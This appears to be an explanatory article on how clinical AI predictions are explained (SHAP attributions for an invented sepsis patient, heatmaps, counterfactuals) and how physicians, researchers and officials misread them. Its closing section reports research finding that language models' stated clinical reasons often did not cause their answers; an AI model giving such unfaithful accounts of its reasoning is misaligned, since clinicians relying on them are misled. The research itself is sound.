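# Explaining clinical AI to physicians, researchers and public officials, and the effect on misreading

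## What an explanation of a clinical prediction shows

A clinical decision support system is software that gives health workers a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. The earliest ones, from the late 1950s, applied rules that people had written. Modern ones often use machine learning. Developers fit a model to past patients' records, and the model uses a new patient's record to calculate a number, such as a risk of 20%. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts of these systems. The back end runs the model on the electronic health record, which holds test results, diagnoses and treatments, and sometimes notes and images. The front end is the screen, which shows patient data, alerts, recommendations and, in some systems, an explanation. An explanation is whatever the system shows to account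 for its output, such as a bar chart, a coloured patch on an X-ray or a paragraph of text.

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common target for such software because early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US maker of health record software, sells a model that computes a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, its second version was running in 731 hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed that version through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The score needs careful reading even without an explanation. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 20 is above the threshold at Michigan but below it at Emory.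 Between 13% and 26% of the visits that crossed the threshold involved sepsis, depending on the site.

One reason to explain a prediction is that people may not act on it otherwise. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. On past calls, the system alone recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did no better than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on them. The alerts didn't show which part of the conversation had triggered them or how certain the system was, and Amann and colleagues suspect that this made dispatchers trust the system less. The trial didn't test this, since it had no arm with explanations, and dispatchers might have ignored the alerts simply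 because the system raised many false alarms.

Regulation also encourages explanation. In the United States, some decision support software is exempt from the rules for medical devices if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations. January 2026 guidance from the regulator, the FDA, recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, method, underlying data and validation results. The guidance excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because there is no time for the review. In the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. It applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on which annex of the act covers the system. *Article 86* allows a person seriously affected by a decision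 to ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, but only for systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. None of these texts prescribes a particular kind of explanation.

### Feature attribution, worked for one patient

The following patient and model are invented. A 68-year-old woman is on a general ward with a suspected infection. A model estimates the probability that she will deteriorate (die or need intensive care) within 48 hours. Its two inputs are her blood lactate, which is high, and whether staff have given her antibiotics, which they have. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen. The model's estimate is 20%. A chart beside the estimate starts from 10%, adds 16 percentage points for lactate and subtracts 6 for antibiotics.

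That chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share of the prediction. A common way to compute the shares is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the proceeds:

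$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that excludes input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the output when input $i$ also becomes known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, interpret the fraction in front as the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the inputs become known one at a time in random order. The share $\phi_i$ is the average change that input $i$ brings over all possible orders.

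The calculation for the woman on the ward needs four values. The output is 10%, the average over all patients, when neither input is known. It is 30% with high lactate alone, 8% with "antibiotics given" alone, and 20% with both. The two inputs can be added in either order, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Change from lactate | Change from "antibiotics given" |
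|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then antibiotics | 30 − 10 = +20 | 20 − 30 = −10 |
| Antibiotics, then lactate | 20 − 8 = +12 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Average | (20 + 12)/2 = +16 | (−2 − 10)/2 = −6 |

The starting value and the shares add up to the output (10 + 16 − 6 = 20). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only one way of dividing the output has this property and two others: a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs.

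The proof determines how to divide the output once the values $v(S)$ are fixed, but it does not determine those values, so two correct charts can differ. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the output for "lactate alone" has to be some kind of average. One option is to average the output over patients who also have high lactate. Another is to keep the woman's lactate, fill in the antibiotics entry from people in a reference group, whatever their lactate, and average the results. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two averages agree only when the inputs are independent. Lactate and antibiotics are not independent, since staff treat the patients who look ill.

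The explanation also depends on which patients the chart uses for comparison. If the chart starts from patients with high lactate rather than from all patients, it begins at 30% and attributes the whole difference of −10 points to antibiotics and none to lactate. The model, the patient and the output of 20% are unchanged. Explanations can also differ widely between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

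Real systems have more inputs, and the number of groups grows quickly. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, an FDA-authorised test whose makers publish SHAP values for it, uses up to 22 measurements, including lactate, according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026). Twenty-two inputs form about 4.2 million groups, so software estimates the shares from a sample or, for models made of decision trees, uses the trees' structure to compute them exactly in reasonable time.

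### Other kinds of explanation

A heatmap does for an image roughly what the bar chart does for a table of values. Grad-CAM, the usual method in medical imaging, takes the patterns a neural network extracts in a late layer, weights each by its effect on the score for a given diagnosis, and overlays the result on the image as colour. Unlike SHAP values, the colours do not add up to the output. On a chest X-ray, they show where the influential patterns lie, but not whether the shape of the lung, its density or a tube in the chest affected the score.

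A more basic defect of some heatmap methods is that their maps do not show what the network learned. Researchers can test for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and redrawing the map. If the map barely changes, the method fails. In the results that Sarpong and Commey collect, simple gradient maps pass, guided backpropagation fails, and outcomes for the Grad-CAM family vary by version.

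A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. For the woman, it might be that the model's output would have been above 30% with no antibiotics on record. The figure must exceed 30% because the 30% for lactate alone is an average over patients with antibiotics, who are at 20%, and patients without. People often explain things by contrast, so this form is easy to follow. Amann and colleagues note that the hard part is finding meaningful counterfactuals. A method has to choose among many possible changes, and some, such as making the patient twenty years younger, are not useful on a ward.

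Some explanations show earlier patients who resemble the current one, such as five who had high lactate and were given antibiotics, one of whom deteriorated. This format is attractive because clinicians routinely reason from cases. But the selection depends on how the software measures similarity, and five patients are far too few to confirm a risk of 20%.

Language models, programs that generate text, can also supply reasons in prose, such as "Her risk is raised because of high lactate, partly offset by antibiotic treatment." Such a sentence may have no connection with the calculation that produced the 20%. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a system designed to address this problem. Its language model interprets the user's question and picks a method from a fixed list, and ordinary code then runs that method on the prediction model. The numbers are then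 genuine, but the wording around them can still be misleading. For example, "offset by antibiotic treatment" suggests that the treatment lowered the patient's risk, when the −6 describes only how the model calculated its prediction.

The explanations of the woman's 20% so far are all local, meaning that each accounts for one prediction. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over many cases, for example by ranking inputs by the average size of their shares across a year's admissions. The two can differ because an input with a large share for one patient may hardly matter for the rest.

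Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are simple enough to read directly. In a regression, the explanation is built in because each coefficient is the weight of an input. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value is that weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the first version of Epic's model as a regression with fixed coefficients and the second as a combination of many decision trees. A large collection of trees has no short list of weights to read, so a separate method has to produce an explanation after the fact. More than 80% of the 31 clinical studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed used after-the-fact methods. Built-in explanations also have limits, because a physician can't read a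 regression with hundreds of inputs.

### Interpretation error and three other failures

Suppose the physician concludes from the −6 that the antibiotics have cut the woman's risk by six points. This is an interpretation error, or misreading, which is a conclusion that a reader draws from an output or explanation that does not support it. The chart shows how the model's output changes when the antibiotics entry is included. The output may fall because staff in this hospital give antibiotics early to the patients they are watching closely, in which case the close watching could account for the lower risk. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions describe associations, and that they describe causes only under assumptions that authors rarely state and data rarely meet. The antibiotics may well be helping her, but the physician cannot learn that from the chart.

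A question is in scope if the reader can answer it from the explanation on display. For the woman's chart, "Which input raised the output?" is in scope. "Should we continue the antibiotics?" is out of scope, and so is "Is lactate the most important input in general?", which requires a global explanation. Xuan and colleagues give an example of a reader drawing an out-of-scope conclusion from a bar chart. The reader correctly identifies the inputs that mattered most, then wrongly infers that increasing an input with a negative share would improve the outcome.

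Clear presentation does not prevent misreading. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants were good at reading what an explanation stated but poor at recognising what it left unspecified. The types of explanation they understood best were also the most likely to mislead them, while counterfactuals, which they understood less well, misled them less. Interpretation errors vary, but in all of them the reader correctly understands what the explanation states and then infers more than it supports.

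Three other failures can look the same from the bedside, and the same patient can illustrate each of them.

The model may be wrong. If the hospital checked a thousand patients for whom the output was 20% and found that 400 of them had deteriorated, the model would be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't match observed frequencies. The woman's risk would then be about twice what the screen shows, even if the +16 and −6 were exact and the physician read them perfectly. Models that perform poorly do reach hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that in two county emergency departments the first version of Epic's model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and that 7.6% of its alerts were right. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among the possible reasons for that version's poor results.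 An antibiotic order often means that a clinician already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on it may be repeating what the staff know. The developers of the Sepsis ImmunoScore deliberately left treatments out, but the second version of Epic's model still includes medication.

An explanation may also misdescribe the model. Suppose a flawed approximation gives lactate +7 and antibiotics +3. The bars still lead from 10% to 20%, so the total does not reveal the error, and a physician who reads the chart correctly will wrongly believe that the antibiotics entry raised the output. Amann and colleagues warn that an after-the-fact method is often a simpler model that imitates the original, and that for some patients it imitates badly or uses different inputs. By contrast, a chart that starts from patients with high lactate and shows −10 for antibiotics is correct for that starting point,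 and it misleads only if the screen does not state the starting point.

Over-reliance is following a system's advice when it is wrong. Suppose the system recommends routine observation for any output below 25%. The physician reads the chart correctly and notices that the woman is confused and her blood pressure is falling, but keeps her on routine observation because the system recommends it. She deteriorates overnight. The FDA calls the underlying tendency automation bias, a term that also covers failing to act because no alert appeared, and warns in its guidance that urgency makes it worse. A physician who misread the −6 as proof that the treatment was working might have made the same decision, so counting wrong decisions is not enough to distinguish misreading from over-reliance.

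## Finding out who reads the explanation and for which decision

The physician who mistook the −6 for a treatment effect had a question the chart could not answer. A researcher who wanted to know whether the model uses treatment data could read the same bar correctly. Whether readers go wrong depends partly on what they want to find out, so a designer has to learn this before choosing an explanation. Developers often don't involve the readers at all. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies that explained models of patients' voices and speech, and none reported evaluating the explanations with their intended users.

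For each group of readers, the designer should record the decision they face, the time they have, what they already know, the harm an error could do and the questions they ask. On the ward, the decision might be whether to move the woman to intensive care tonight. The physician has a few minutes and won't read a long note about the chart's starting value. The physician knows what high lactate means, but perhaps not that the bars describe the model rather than the woman's body. An error could kill the woman or take an intensive care bed from someone who needs it more. The physician may also have a question that no chart of this model can answer. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) take a similar approach in *Human-centered XAI*, where they design explanations for a system that supports diagnosis in children. Before any design work, they have the developer establish who will use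 the system, for which tasks, and what an explanation is for.

### Interviews, think-aloud sessions and question lists

The simplest way to fill in the record is to ask people, preferably with a concrete case in front of them. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto. Those in intensive care imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they weren't worried about. Those in emergency medicine imagined a patient who looked well but whom the system ranked as high risk. The interviewers asked how they would check the alert, what they do now when an alert surprises them, and what they would want to know about the system. The clinicians wanted explanations partly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, a use that a designer thinking only about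 the choice at the bedside would have missed.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, build the interview around the reader's own questions. They tried this with a team developing a system to predict unplanned hospital admissions and similar events. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions for the system and explained why they would ask them and what a good answer would look like. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked what they could do to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about the system's performance. Their reasons were useful because people asked "why" for different purposes. Some wanted to understand the patient better, and others wanted to judge whether the prediction was reliable. Each person asked between three and twelve questions, and experience with AI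 affected how many, so a short list may reflect inexperience rather than modest needs.

Interviews only work if people know what they want. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), one designer says that clinicians struggle to specify the information they need because they may not fully know it themselves. Designers can also misunderstand the answers. Another designer recalled that clinicians asked for the evidence for and against an AI decision and were shown feature attributions. But a clinician who says "evidence" may well mean test results or published trials.

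A think-aloud session avoids part of this problem. The reader comments continuously while using a prototype, so the designer hears conclusions as they form, including the wrong ones. A physician who looks at the −6 and says "good, the antibiotics are working" has revealed a misreading that would probably not have come up in an interview about information needs.

When readers are hard to reach, a designer can start from a ready-made list of questions. An influential one is the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled in *Questioning the AI*. They drafted it from the explanation methods then available and extended it by interviewing 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM. It has about 50 questions in nine categories, such as "why", "what if" and "performance". Much of the list is second-hand, because the interviewees were mostly reporting what their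 users asked. It also has gaps. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applied it to 12 think-aloud sessions with art historians and added 11 questions.

The categories fitted the hospital project fairly well, but sorting a question into a category can change its meaning. Six people had asked how to reduce a patient's risk. The team filed this under "how to be that", the category for getting a different prediction, and chose a method that finds input changes that would lower the model's output. The first version listed past emergency visits and mood disorders among the things to change. The team then excluded inputs that nobody can change and linked the others to practical help, such as programmes for giving up smoking. This made the advice usable, and medical guidelines may well support it. But the model's output still determined which factors appeared, even though the clinicians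 had asked about the patient. It is safer to write down each question in the reader's own words and mark those the planned explanation does not cover.

### What clinicians and developers wanted in Zurich

Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, used several of these methods on one system while it was being designed in the neurocritical care unit of the University Hospital Zurich. The system predicted whether a patient with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm would, within 48 hours, develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a later shortage of blood in part of the brain. The study is older than much of the evidence on clinical explanations (its data are from October 2020 to December 2021), but it shows unusually clearly how two groups can want different things from the same screen.

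The study counts 112 participants, only four of them developers and the rest clinicians. Ninety-five physicians and nurses answered a survey, three clinicians and three developers joined a focus group, and the researchers held 11 interviews. In seven of the interviews, clinicians thought aloud while using a prototype.

Clinicians in the survey were keen to use the system, rating their willingness at an average of 6.4 on a seven-point scale. Gender, profession and years of experience explained less than 2% of the variation in this willingness, while expectations about the system's usefulness and ease of use explained about 16%. The focus group then established that an attending physician needed to see within minutes whether a raised score made sense and whether to order an emergency CT scan. The prototype therefore showed an overall risk score at the top. It displayed the Shapley values below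 the score, as bars for facts known at admission and as a heatmap for blood results that changed over time.

The developers had added these values so that clinicians could understand what the model was doing, but the clinicians mostly wanted to know whether the result was plausible for their patient. One attending physician found the bars sensible but dismissed the heatmap, saying "I am not a mathematician". The physician wanted to know what staff had done on the day the risk peaked and whether the patient had then developed the condition. Another question was whether mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull, would reduce the risk.

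The two groups also trusted different things. The developers considered the data the most reliable guide, because the model had picked out the factors that predicted best. The clinicians treated the prediction as only part of the evidence, since the system could not register that a patient had stopped moving an arm. The developers hoped that machine learning would find unknown patterns, but the clinicians wanted it to rely on relationships that clinical studies had already established. A resident physician who saw that a high white blood cell count had raised the score wondered whether this was a random correlation.

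That doubt was reasonable because the model had learned from only 143 patients. The contrast between the groups is also plausible, but the evidence about developers comes from four people building one system in one hospital. Bienefeld and colleagues also warn that clinicians who accept only what fits established medicine may dismiss a correct prediction, or accept a wrong one because it looks familiar.

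Bienefeld and colleagues worried most that clinicians would misread what-if tools, which let the user change an input and watch the score move. A clinician might use such a tool to try to answer the question about mannitol. If the clinician lowered the value for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and the score fell, they might take this for a fall in the patient's real risk, although the model had learned only correlations. This is the same error as reading the woman's −6 as the effect of her antibiotics. The study did not measure how often clinicians would make this error, but it shows that at least one of them was already asking the kind of question that leads to it.

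### Job titles, knowledge and goals

The Zurich study divides its readers by job, as much of the research does. Other work ranks them from novice to expert. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that both schemes hide differences that matter. A doctor and a patient are both "end users" of a medical system, yet they know different things. An auditor may need the same detail as the engineer who built the model but lack the engineer's training.

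Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can be about machine learning, about the field the data come from or about the wider social setting. Needs range from long-term goals, such as trust in a model, through objectives, such as justifying a decision, to tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. The woman's physician has formal and personal knowledge of medicine, some practice with risk scores and perhaps no theory of machine learning. This knowledge does not determine the physician's objective, which could be to treat the woman, to justify a decision to her family or to report a fault in the model.

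Physicians who do research show why the separation is useful. Suppose the woman's physician also studies sepsis. At night, the physician has to decide whether she needs intensive care. The next day, the physician studies whether lactate predicts deterioration across a year's admissions. The physician's title and knowledge are the same, but the second question requires a global explanation, and there are weeks to study it. One attending physician in Zurich switched between these goals in a single comment, saying that the system was hard to trust because creatinine kept appearing as a contributor without any support in the literature, but that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new biomarker.

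Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, also warn that professional titles create false divisions, but their own categories create some too. They list doctors as "operators", who know the field well and the technology poorly, and put researchers with engineers among the "developers", who know the technology well and the field poorly. A physician who does research fits neither description, although Dhar and colleagues allow one person to hold several roles.

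A small interview study supports the case against relying on job titles. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Six of the 14 said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. Only two said it depends on experience, with junior staff needing more. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that the need fades as people get used to a tool, so a record of readers' needs goes out of date.

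Clinicians' specialty affects what they must decide and how much time they have to read an explanation. In Toronto, intensive care clinicians had to respond to an alarm about a patient already in their care, while emergency clinicians had to decide how urgently to see someone who had just arrived. In the emergency department, a short list of the most important inputs was useful for directing attention. Neither group found examples of similar past patients appealing under time pressure, though they thought such examples could help with diagnosis. A radiologist with an hour for a difficult scan might well prefer a different kind of explanation.

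The label "public official" is even less precise. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people, most of whom had taken part in COVID-19 policy discussions. In high-income countries, 72% valued an explicit statement of a forecast's uncertainty, compared with 23% in low-income countries. The subgroups were small (19 respondents worked in low-income countries), and the survey was about forecasts for populations rather than explanations of one patient's risk. Still, a gap that wide makes it hard to design explanations for officials as one group.

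Officials within a single country also differ in their work, resources and powers. Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, interviewed 23 staff of state and local health departments in three US states, who held 34 roles between them. State departments concentrated on surveillance and local ones on managing cases. Some counties had the equivalent of one half-time nurse for all of public health. Crouch and colleagues note that a what-if scenario should leave out masks where the jurisdiction does not allow mask mandates.

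The newest evidence suggests that how much transparency people ask for depends more on the stakes than on a little technical knowledge. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a mixed panel that included health professionals, patients, software developers and students. Participants rated the minimum transparency they would require before accepting each of five uses of AI. The average rose from about 6.5 out of 10 for a public information tool to above 7.7 for one that influences treatment. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on how explanation methods work, and where they fail, changed the ratings by at most 0.25 points. The panel was small and self-selected, and longer teaching might have had more effect. The ratings also don't measure understanding, so a briefing could change how someone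 reads a chart without changing whether they ask for it.

Job titles are still useful for recruiting interviewees, and hospital software records who has logged in as a ward physician, though not what that person understands about SHAP. Designers should treat a title as a first guess and correct it once they know what the reader is deciding and what the reader already understands. They can then design for "physicians deciding about one patient tonight" rather than "physicians", and move a reader to a different group when that reader takes up a different decision.

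The record for the woman's hospital could look like the table below. The physician's column has the most evidence, from the interviews in Zurich, Toronto and Australia. The researcher's column has the least, because the developers in Zurich were building a model rather than studying a disease. The official's column draws on the work on epidemics and the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, which assigns regulators to review safety, accountability and adherence to standards. The times for researchers and officials are estimates.

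| | Physician on the ward | Researcher | Public official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to move the woman to intensive care or change her treatment | Whether a pattern in the model, such as the large share for lactate, deserves a study | Whether hospitals in the region should buy the system or go on using it |
| Time available | Minutes | Weeks or months | Weeks, or days in an outbreak |
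| Knowledge brought | Medicine and this patient; often little about how the model works | Statistics and study design; experience of the ward varies | Law, budgets and local services; knowledge of modelling varies widely |
| Cost of an error | Harm to one patient, from missed deterioration or needless treatment | A false finding that later studies build on | Harm or wasted money across many hospitals |
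| Questions asked | Why is her estimate above average? Does it fit what I see? What can I do to lower her risk? | Which inputs matter across all patients? Whose records trained the model? Is the link with lactate causal? | For which patients does the system work worse? What would change if we acted? Does it meet the standards? |
| Questions the woman's chart can answer | Only the first | None | None |

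## Listing the ways explanations are misread

Readers can use the woman's chart to answer only one of the nine questions in that table, but they may use it to answer the other eight as well. The resulting errors fall into a few recognisable kinds, some about the model and the worst about the patient.

### The baseline and the scale

The chart starts from 10%, which is the model's average output over a comparison group. A physician might misread this as the woman's own risk before she fell ill, or as her risk if her lactate returned to normal. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the "average" patient may not be a typical one. An average of 10% could come from a ward where nine patients in ten are at 5% and the tenth is at 55%.

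Readers can also mistake the unit. The −6 means the model's output falls by six percentage points, not by 6%. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* gives an example in which a patient's shares sum to −0.1915 and the predicted risk is about 36% lower than the average patient's. The two figures are consistent if the average risk is about 53%, because 19 points is about 36% of 53. A reader who took the 36% for percentage points would nearly double the difference.

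Software for models made of decision trees often computes the shares in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. On that scale, the four values behind the woman's chart give about +1.2 for lactate and −0.4 for antibiotics. A reader who takes these for percentage points would conclude that lactate hardly matters.

### Changed inputs and other patients

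A physician who wonders what the model's output would be without the antibiotics entry might add the six points back and get 26%. The correct answer is 30%, the output for high lactate alone. The −6 is the average of −10, the change when the model has the lactate value, and −2, the change when it doesn't. The woman's lactate is known, so only the −10 applies to her. Changing the entry to "not given" would raise the output above 30%, as in her counterfactual explanation. If half the patients behind the 30% received antibiotics, the output for "not given" would be 40%, since 30% is midway between 20% and 40%.

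Adding the six points back would work for an additive model, one whose output is a sum of separate terms for each input:

$$f(x)=c+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

In such a model, antibiotics would change the output by the same amount at any lactate level. Adding the inputs in either order would give −6, and hiding the entry would give 26%. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what can happen in other models. A doctor has a 43-year-old patient whose age has a share of −0.22 in a prediction of heart disease. A plot of many patients shows the share rising with age, so the doctor infers that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. In one of the paper's models, the plot rises this way but the patient's predicted risk falls with age, because changing the age also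 changes the shares of other inputs.

For a similar reason, readers are wrong to generalise one patient's shares to other patients. Given only that a patient has had antibiotics, the model lowers its output from 10% to 8%, so the −6 does not apply to everyone. In another of Günther and colleagues' examples, even patients of nearly the same age have shares for age with opposite signs.

Counterfactual explanations avoid the arithmetic, but readers also apply them to cases they don't cover. A screen might show that the woman's output would have been below 10% if her lactate had been 2 rather than 4 millimoles per litre. The physician may assume that a lactate of 1.5 would also give an output below 10%, that the statement will still hold tomorrow when her other entries have changed, and that it holds for a similar patient. Günther and colleagues describe a loan applicant making the same three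 assumptions, and show a model made of many decision trees for which all three are false, though the applicant couldn't tell this from the explanation.

### Causes in the patient

Reading the −6 as the benefit of the antibiotics is more dangerous, because a physician might act on it. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that this error can occur even when the model is good and the explanation is accurate. Training adjusts a model until its predictions match recorded outcomes as closely as possible, which requires no causal knowledge. The model learns associations that depend on which patients and facts the records include. An attribution shows how the model uses those associations, so it describes the model, and indirectly the data, but does not explain the disease. The argument applies equally to a regression that anyone can read, because its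 coefficients are associations too.

To show this, Carriero and colleagues simulated 20,000 hospital patients, setting the causes of kidney disease themselves. They trained a model on these patients to diagnose the disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. The model was well calibrated, and it ranked a patient with the disease above one without it 80% of the time, but its SHAP values were a poor guide to the causes.

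| Input | Role in the simulated disease | What the SHAP values showed | Tempting wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease | The smallest contribution | Smoking hardly matters |
| Age | Raises the risk of kidney disease | Older patients had lower predicted risk | Age protects the kidneys |
| Insulin prescription | Has no effect on kidney disease | The largest contribution | Stopping insulin would help |

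Smoking contributed little because the model already had the patient's hypertension, which carried most of the same information. Older age lowered the predicted risk because all the patients were in hospital. Older people are admitted for many reasons, so a younger patient was more likely to have kidney disease. The model used insulin as a proxy for diabetes, which causes kidney disease but was missing from the records. A patient who stopped taking insulin because of the chart could be seriously harmed.

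The simulation shows that accurate prediction isn't enough to make attributions causal. It is also evidence against judging a model by whether its reasons match established medicine, as the clinicians in Zurich did. They would have seen the reversed effect of age as a fault, but it was correct for patients in hospital. Because the simulation was built to contain the three traps, it can't show how common they are in real models.

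The entry for the woman's antibiotics could raise or lower the model's output depending on the hospital, even if the drug works equally well in each. In her hospital, the entry may contribute −6 because treated patients are watched closely. In a hospital that keeps antibiotics for the sickest patients, it may raise the output. The +16 for lactate also does not mean that lowering her lactate would help, because removing it from her blood would not give her tissues any more oxygen.

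A causal reading needs support from outside the chart. The best support is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. Without one, researchers can estimate a treatment's effect from records under strong assumptions, mainly that the records include whatever influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, and that the selection of patients did not itself create the association. Carriero and colleagues note that such assumptions typically hold for at most one input, such as a treatment, so meeting them for antibiotics would not justify a causal reading of lactate. Even if the woman's model met every assumption for antibiotics, their effect on her risk would be the difference between her outputs with and without them, not the SHAP value. With the 40% worked out above, that difference is 20 points, while the SHAP value is 6.

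Some variants of SHAP include causal knowledge in the calculation. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) mentions several, including asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders that fit a known causal sequence. If high lactate prompts staff to give antibiotics, the calculation uses only the order that begins with lactate, and the woman's shares become +20 and −10. The physician still can't tell whether the drug or the closer watching accounts for the −10. Many such methods also need a diagram of what causes what, which Carriero and colleagues say is rarely available for clinical models. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the diagram from the data, using an algorithm whose standard form assumes that the records include every common cause, but the records in the kidney example omitted diabetes.

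### The location of a heatmap

Now suppose the woman has a chest X-ray, and a second system flags pneumonia and colours her lower right lung. The physician may reason that the system looked in the right place and must have seen signs of pneumonia there. But the colour shows only that patterns in that area raised the score. Those patterns could be signs of pneumonia or something else, and the flag could be wrong.

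Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a plausible heatmap is a sign of a correct flag. They trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and checked the flags at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. For each flag, they measured how strongly the heatmap's colour was concentrated on the chest. A value of 1 means the colour is spread evenly over the image. For one network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. At both US hospitals, this measure separated that network's correct flags from its wrong ones no better than chance. It did better in Hanoi, but still worse than the network's confidence.

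Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a real finding. For networks of a common design, the link between map and score is exact:

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v)=HW\,(z_c-b_c)$$

Here $M_c(u,v)$ is the map's value for diagnosis $c$ at position $(u,v)$, $HW$ is the number of positions, $z_c$ is the network's score for the diagnosis and $b_c$ is a constant. The full map is the score spread out over the image, so a physician cannot use it as a second opinion on that score. (Grad-CAM displays only the positive values, which is why the visible colours don't add up to the output.)

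The measure registers only whether the colour is on the chest, not whether it is on the diseased spot. The maps were also imprecise in locating disease. On one set of Stanford images, the peak of the better network's map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists had marked. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show how often physicians are reassured by a map they shouldn't trust.

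### A language model's written reasons

Physicians can easily read too much into a language model's written reasons because colleagues explain themselves in the same form. If a model recommends intensive care for the woman and cites her lactate, her confusion and her age, the physician may read this as a record of how the model reached its answer. It is safer to treat the text as statements to check against her notes and an argument to judge on its merits. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. Grading the text therefore can't show whether the stated reasons caused the answer. To test that, someone has to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

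Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. In one case, about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart vessel, a model chose an answer based on DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the jaw and the palate did not, although the model had listed them as a reason.

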